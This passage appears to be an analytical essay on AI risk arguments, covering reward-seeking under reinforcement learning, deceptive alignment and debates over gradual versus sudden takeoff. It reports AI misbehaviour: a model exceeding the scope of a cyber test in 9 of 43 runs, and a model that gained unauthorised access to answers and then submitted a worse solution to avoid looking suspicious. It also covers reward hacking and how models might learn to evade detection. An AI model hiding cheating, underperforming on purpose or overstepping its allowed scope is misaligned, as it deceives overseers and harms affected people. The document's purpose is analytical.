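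Suppose half of a model's attempts begin by guessing what the grader checks. The grader doesn't check for such guesses, but these attempts score 0.6 on average and the others 0.5. If each round of training reweights attempts in proportion to their scores, the share that begin with a guess rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent after one round and about 86 percent after ten.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework that splits the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. A trick that works in one of 1,000 environments is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics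 of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

This argument closely resembles the 2019 argument that varied tasks favour search. It also suggests that a model's inclinations could change substantially as developers steadily broaden its training, even without a jump in capability. It explains why reward-seeking could spread, but is not itself evidence that any particular large model has a hidden objective.

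### Bad behaviour with an uncertain cause

Many reports of AI misbehaviour don't show what goal the model was pursuing. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing agent that drove its boat in circles to collect points but had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

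In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This count establishes bad behaviour, but by itself it doesn't show whether the model was seeking a high score, had misunderstood the limits of the exercise or had some lasting aim of its own.

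Another case is closer to the clumsy deception that optimists expect. Højmark and colleagues recount an episode from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". So at least one model has tried to hide its cheating and given itself away. This supports the view that weaker models will get caught, though hiding a single cheat is very different from hiding an objective throughout training. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so developers can't assume they will keep catching the same share of such attempts.

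Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unknown misalignment running through all of its models' behaviour is very unlikely. One of its reasons is experience with earlier models, a continuity argument that works only if new models are enough like old ones. The company lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal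 version of the report. It assesses Anthropic's evidence, so it doesn't show that the models have a wrong objective. It does suggest a problem for trial and error, because limited capability provides less reassurance as models become more capable, even if progress is smooth.

### Is "mesa-optimizer" the right description?

One objection to the 2019 argument is that trained networks may not closely resemble the mesa-optimizers it describes. A language model could be a large collection of context-dependent habits, with no single objective and no internal search. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this. They say that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also say that they assume rather than show that search leads to coherent objectives. The findings on reward-seeking fit the objection fairly well, since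 Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may have in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

The reply is that a model that competently pursues something its developers didn't intend can do harm whether it runs an explicit search or relies on a mass of learned habits. The o3 experiment measured how beliefs about the grader changed the model's behaviour, which didn't require knowing what algorithm the model was running.

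I think this reply works for wrong objectives in general but is weaker for deceptive alignment. A model with a habit of pleasing graders can behave badly when no grader is present, but the habit alone gives it no reason to protect itself from retraining. To do that, it would have to care about what happens after the next update and act on that concern fairly consistently. This requires something more unified than a collection of habits, though not necessarily a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

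## Whether the case for AI risk survives without a sudden jump

Adamczewski complained in 2019 that the arguments without a sudden jump were much less detailed than Bostrom's, and he asked people who prioritise AI to say which argument moves them. He described three attitudes that someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might have:

- They rely on arguments that need a jump, and they think a jump is probable. If they stopped thinking so, they would change their priorities.
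- They have reasons that don't need a jump.
- They work on AI because a jump is possible. Its probability makes no difference to them, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future.

He called these attitudes stylised and expected many people to hold a mixture. One commenter thought he had missed a common variant of the first attitude, in which a jump is unlikely but likely enough to prepare for. People with this view would switch to working on another problem if the probability fell far enough. The commenter had the impression many people who worry about a jump consider it less than 50 percent likely, but couldn't say how many.

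How much the probability of a jump matters depends on how dangerous gradual progress would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jump carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and gradual progress carries none. Someone who lowers their probability of a jump from 50 to 10 percent should then lower their estimate of total risk from 20 to 4 percent. But if gradual progress carries a 10 percent risk, the total falls only from 25 to 13 percent. Of those 13 points, 9 come from futures without a jump, so this person has more reason to study those futures than to argue about jumps.

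With the same numbers, the commenter's variant and the third attitude lead to different decisions. If gradual progress is harmless, a 10 percent chance of a jump still leaves a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, which is a lot. Someone who would leave the field once the risk fell below 1 percent would leave when the chance of a jump fell below 2.5 percent, while someone with the third attitude would stay.

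AI Impacts later published a list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI and polled readers on them, which was close to what Adamczewski had asked for.

### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

A month before Adamczewski wrote his essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo came back from a conference surprised by how many different reasons people there had for worrying about AI. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, each of which a person could accept without accepting the others. He saw this variety as weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. If people in a field keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, they may be defending something they already wanted to believe, especially if they consider the belief socially important.

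Ngo also gave a counterexample, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have worried that someone would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. A protest movement at the time might have been just as divided about its reasons, but its overall concern would still have been reasonable.

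The nuclear weapons example shows that a sound concern can have many reasons behind it at once, but it is less helpful for judging cases where one reason fails and another replaces it. Someone who learned that the runaway chain reaction was impossible should have become somewhat less afraid of nuclear weapons, even though the other three reasons still held. So it matters whether people lower their estimate of the risk when they give up an argument for it.

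The arguments could also have changed without anyone changing their mind. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that some people surely thought in 2010 that misuse was the main danger from AI. People with that view may have become a larger part of the community since then.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the sense that the emphasis has since moved again, with people who prioritise the long-run future now paying more attention to AI risks other than extinction. This may be a response to events, since alignment looks more promising than it did, AI is progressing quickly, and people worry about how the United States is governed. But she also sees plausible sociological explanations, and is unsure how far to change her own views in response.

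In an online discussion about who believes in AI risk and why, one participant argued that researchers wouldn't need new arguments if the old ones worked. Another replied that when a researcher describes a problem Bostrom hadn't discussed, such as inner alignment, this isn't evidence that Bostrom was wrong. The first participant agreed about inner alignment, calling it a refinement because it only divides the traditional worry about a system's objective into two possible mismatches. They thought Christiano's "going out with a whimper" was a better example of a real shift. The second participant still considered inner alignment a separate problem, because either mismatch could cause a disaster by itself.

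Whether the second mismatch counts as new makes little difference. If, for illustration, developers have an 80 percent chance of avoiding each mismatch and the two are independent, they have a 64 percent chance of avoiding both either way. It matters more whether the newer argument replaces the premise that critics attacked. Inner alignment gives a further reason to expect systems with the wrong objectives, but critics of the jump mostly doubt that people would fail to notice and correct such systems. Only deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed, addresses that doubt directly.

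### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, whom Adamczewski credited with many of the essay's ideas, explained his own position in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thought that many classic presentations assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI does narrow jobs for years without changing the world much, and then, over perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears with roughly the abilities of a human. He said people had written a good deal about whether such a system would go on to become superintelligent, but very little about why anyone should expect it to appear so suddenly.

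He could more easily imagine AI systems taking over more tasks each year and slowly becoming more general. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then already be far better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems would already exist. He put the chance of a really large jump below 10 percent, and called this number somewhat made up. To illustrate "large", he mentioned Christiano's use of economic growth as a proxy, with a sudden move to a year of 50 percent growth as the extreme case.

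If progress is gradual, Garfinkel expected people to meet mild versions of a problem first. He recalled a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be touching the object. Systems that are better at deception might succeed 90 percent of the time, but with huge numbers of systems in use, people would still catch some. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about half a percent. The argument is good if the systems differ, but much weaker if they are copies of one model, because a trick that fools people once may then fool them every time.

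Adamczewski was less confident about mesa-optimizers and said he still didn't properly understand the idea. He drew one possible reply to the concern from the comparison with evolution. A chimpanzee can't have the goal of spreading its genes because it can't represent genes, and an AI might similarly pursue a crude substitute only while it is too simple to represent what its developers want. Enough training, in enough different environments, might get it through this "unhappy valley". But a model can understand what its developers want without having that as its own goal, and deceptive alignment depends on this possibility.

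Garfinkel replied more generally that under gradual progress, signs of such a problem should appear well before a catastrophe. He knew of none in 2020. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in snapshots of o3 may be one such early sign, although it doesn't show a hidden long-term goal. If so, he was right that warnings would come, but his optimism is justified only if developers also find a remedy that keeps working.

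Garfinkel's probability of an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten since he read *Superintelligence*. Changing one's mind about a jump reduced the risk by at most a factor of five in the invented example above, but Garfinkel had other objections as well. He didn't think developers would build something superintelligent first and only then have to give it a goal. A house-cleaning robot that rips open cushions to get at the dust is no use to anyone, so developers must make progress on giving it the right goals to get a robot worth selling. He also rejected the inference from "most possible goals would lead to terrible behaviour" to "AI will probably behave terribly", since most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open and engineers don't build them that way.

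Garfinkel did not conclude from this that AI was safe. He compared himself to a reader who finds gaps in a published proof, where the theorem may well be true but nobody has yet proved it. He was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many had been made only in "a couple of blog posts", and he wouldn't have felt comfortable telling lots of people to change careers because of them. For example, the economist Robin Hanson had objected to *What failure looks like* that nothing in the economics of delegation suggests that hiring a smarter agent is worse. Christiano replied, and the exchange more or less stopped there. Garfinkel still thought society spent far too little on AI safety and governance, and said it should spend at least five times the cost of the film *The Boss Baby*.

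### Carlsmith's reply

The following year Joe Carlsmith supplied much of the missing detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
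3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

From rough probabilities for these premises he arrived at about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

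In a footnote, Carlsmith names Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo as people who suggest that the arguments have shifted or drifted. He agrees that they have in some places, but he thinks the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, with the wrong objectives, might have reason to disempower humans. He doesn't consider a sudden jump essential to this idea.

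Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas about takeoff that people tend to conflate. Progress could be very fast, or much faster than history would have predicted. It could leave one actor far ahead. AI could speed up further AI development, and in a special case of this, one particular system repeatedly improves itself. He assumes none of the five. He notes that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

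Carlsmith then takes up Garfinkel's expectation that warnings would give people time to respond. He agrees that weaker systems will probably misbehave in ways people can see and correct. But recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch. Warnings may therefore become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause, and people may take their absence as a sign of success. Finally, some developers will carry on despite the warnings because they consider the risk small or the reward large, which puts pressure on more cautious developers.

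Garfinkel and Carlsmith both use climate change as an example. Garfinkel argued that the world is much better off knowing roughly how the climate will change than it would be if the climate changed suddenly and without warning. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. Both are right, which suggests that gradual progress helps most when the people who cause a problem are soon harmed by it. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI may be more immediate than harm from emissions and easier to trace to whoever caused it. He adds that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have.

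Carlsmith's reply refutes the claim that the case for AI risk needs a jump, since none of his six premises requires one. But it doesn't show that the case is just as strong without one. A jump would make the most difference to the fifth premise, which is where correction by humans comes in. Carlsmith says a very rapid rise in capability is a key way for correction to fail, because people have less time to learn, society is in more upheaval, and a lead of a few months becomes a larger advantage. Suppose the other premises together have a probability of 20 percent. If the fifth has a probability of 50 percent, the total risk is 10 percent, but if gradual progress lowers the fifth premise's probability to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 2 percent.

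Carlsmith and Adamczewski disagree less than the footnote suggests. The fear that powerful agents with bad objectives would take control from humans has been fairly constant, but the explanation of why nobody would stop them has changed. Bostrom argued that there would be only one chance and no useful warning. Carlsmith argues that warnings may not be enough when the problem is hard and the incentives are bad. His explanation depends more on how institutions behave, so it is harder to judge by thinking about AI alone.

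### Spikes, trends and speed

Carlsmith calls a takeoff discontinuous if it goes much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted. AI Impacts uses a narrower definition, which requires a particular advance to land far above the trend. Progress that speeds up smoothly can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose a field makes 1 unit of progress in its first year, then 2, 4 and 8. Someone who extended the first year's rate would expect 4 units after four years instead of 15, while someone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted all 15. The series has no jump, but by the fourth year the field takes under seven weeks to make as much progress as it made in the whole first year.

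Garfinkel gave at least a one in three chance that the world will eventually change radically faster than it does now. If it does, he put the chance that the transition takes two years or less below 5 percent. He thought people could adapt to a faster pace if it rose smoothly. That seems right up to a point, but seeing the acceleration coming doesn't reduce the time people need to investigate an accident or pass a law.

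Recent AI progress has felt jumpy to people who measure it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said in the organisation's 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that capabilities spike sharply every 18 months or so. He counted one spike around GPT-4, when models mastered the easier language tasks, another with the first reasoning models, and a third when coding agents started to work well. Three spikes are too few to show a regular pattern. But if they keep coming at that rate, they are part of the trend, and a forecaster who looks back several years should expect the next one.

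Whether an advance looks like a jump also depends on the test. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out, AI systems completely mastered some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, also rose sharply around o1, but Burnham judges that models took about two years to reach its ceiling. A test whose questions are all about equally hard will exaggerate jumps. If a test has 100 tasks that require skill levels between 50 and 52, a model that gains one level a month will score zero until it reaches level 50 and then rise to 100 within two months, although its skill has grown at a constant rate.

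Adamczewski has since worked on MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR and that covers a much wider range of difficulty. An AI system has to rebuild an existing program using the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times, but without the source code. The original programs range from small utilities to software of roughly 100,000 lines, and the method could in principle extend to the largest software ever written. Such a test can show whether ability is growing steadily across several orders of magnitude, where an ordinary test would show only a sudden change from failure to success.

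When Adamczewski recorded the podcast, the best systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. They couldn't yet complete the hardest tasks, though he guessed they would if they could run for longer. He had meant the test to be very hard, but models had already mastered many of his early tasks. He said that even people who try to allow for future progress when deciding how hard a test should be may still underestimate it.

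He had made the opposite mistake about AI's effects on the world. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much bigger changes to the economy and society than had occurred by the time models got half of them right. He suspects that long, messy real-world tasks are inherently hard to turn into a test. He also finds the label "AGI" unhelpful, because AI systems are much better at some things than at others and could have huge effects before they can do everything humans do. This view is closer to Garfinkel's picture of gradual expansion than to a brain in a box. It also means that a sudden rise in test scores needn't bring an equally sudden rise in what AI systems can do to the world, since that depends on which tasks they still can't do and how much control people give them.
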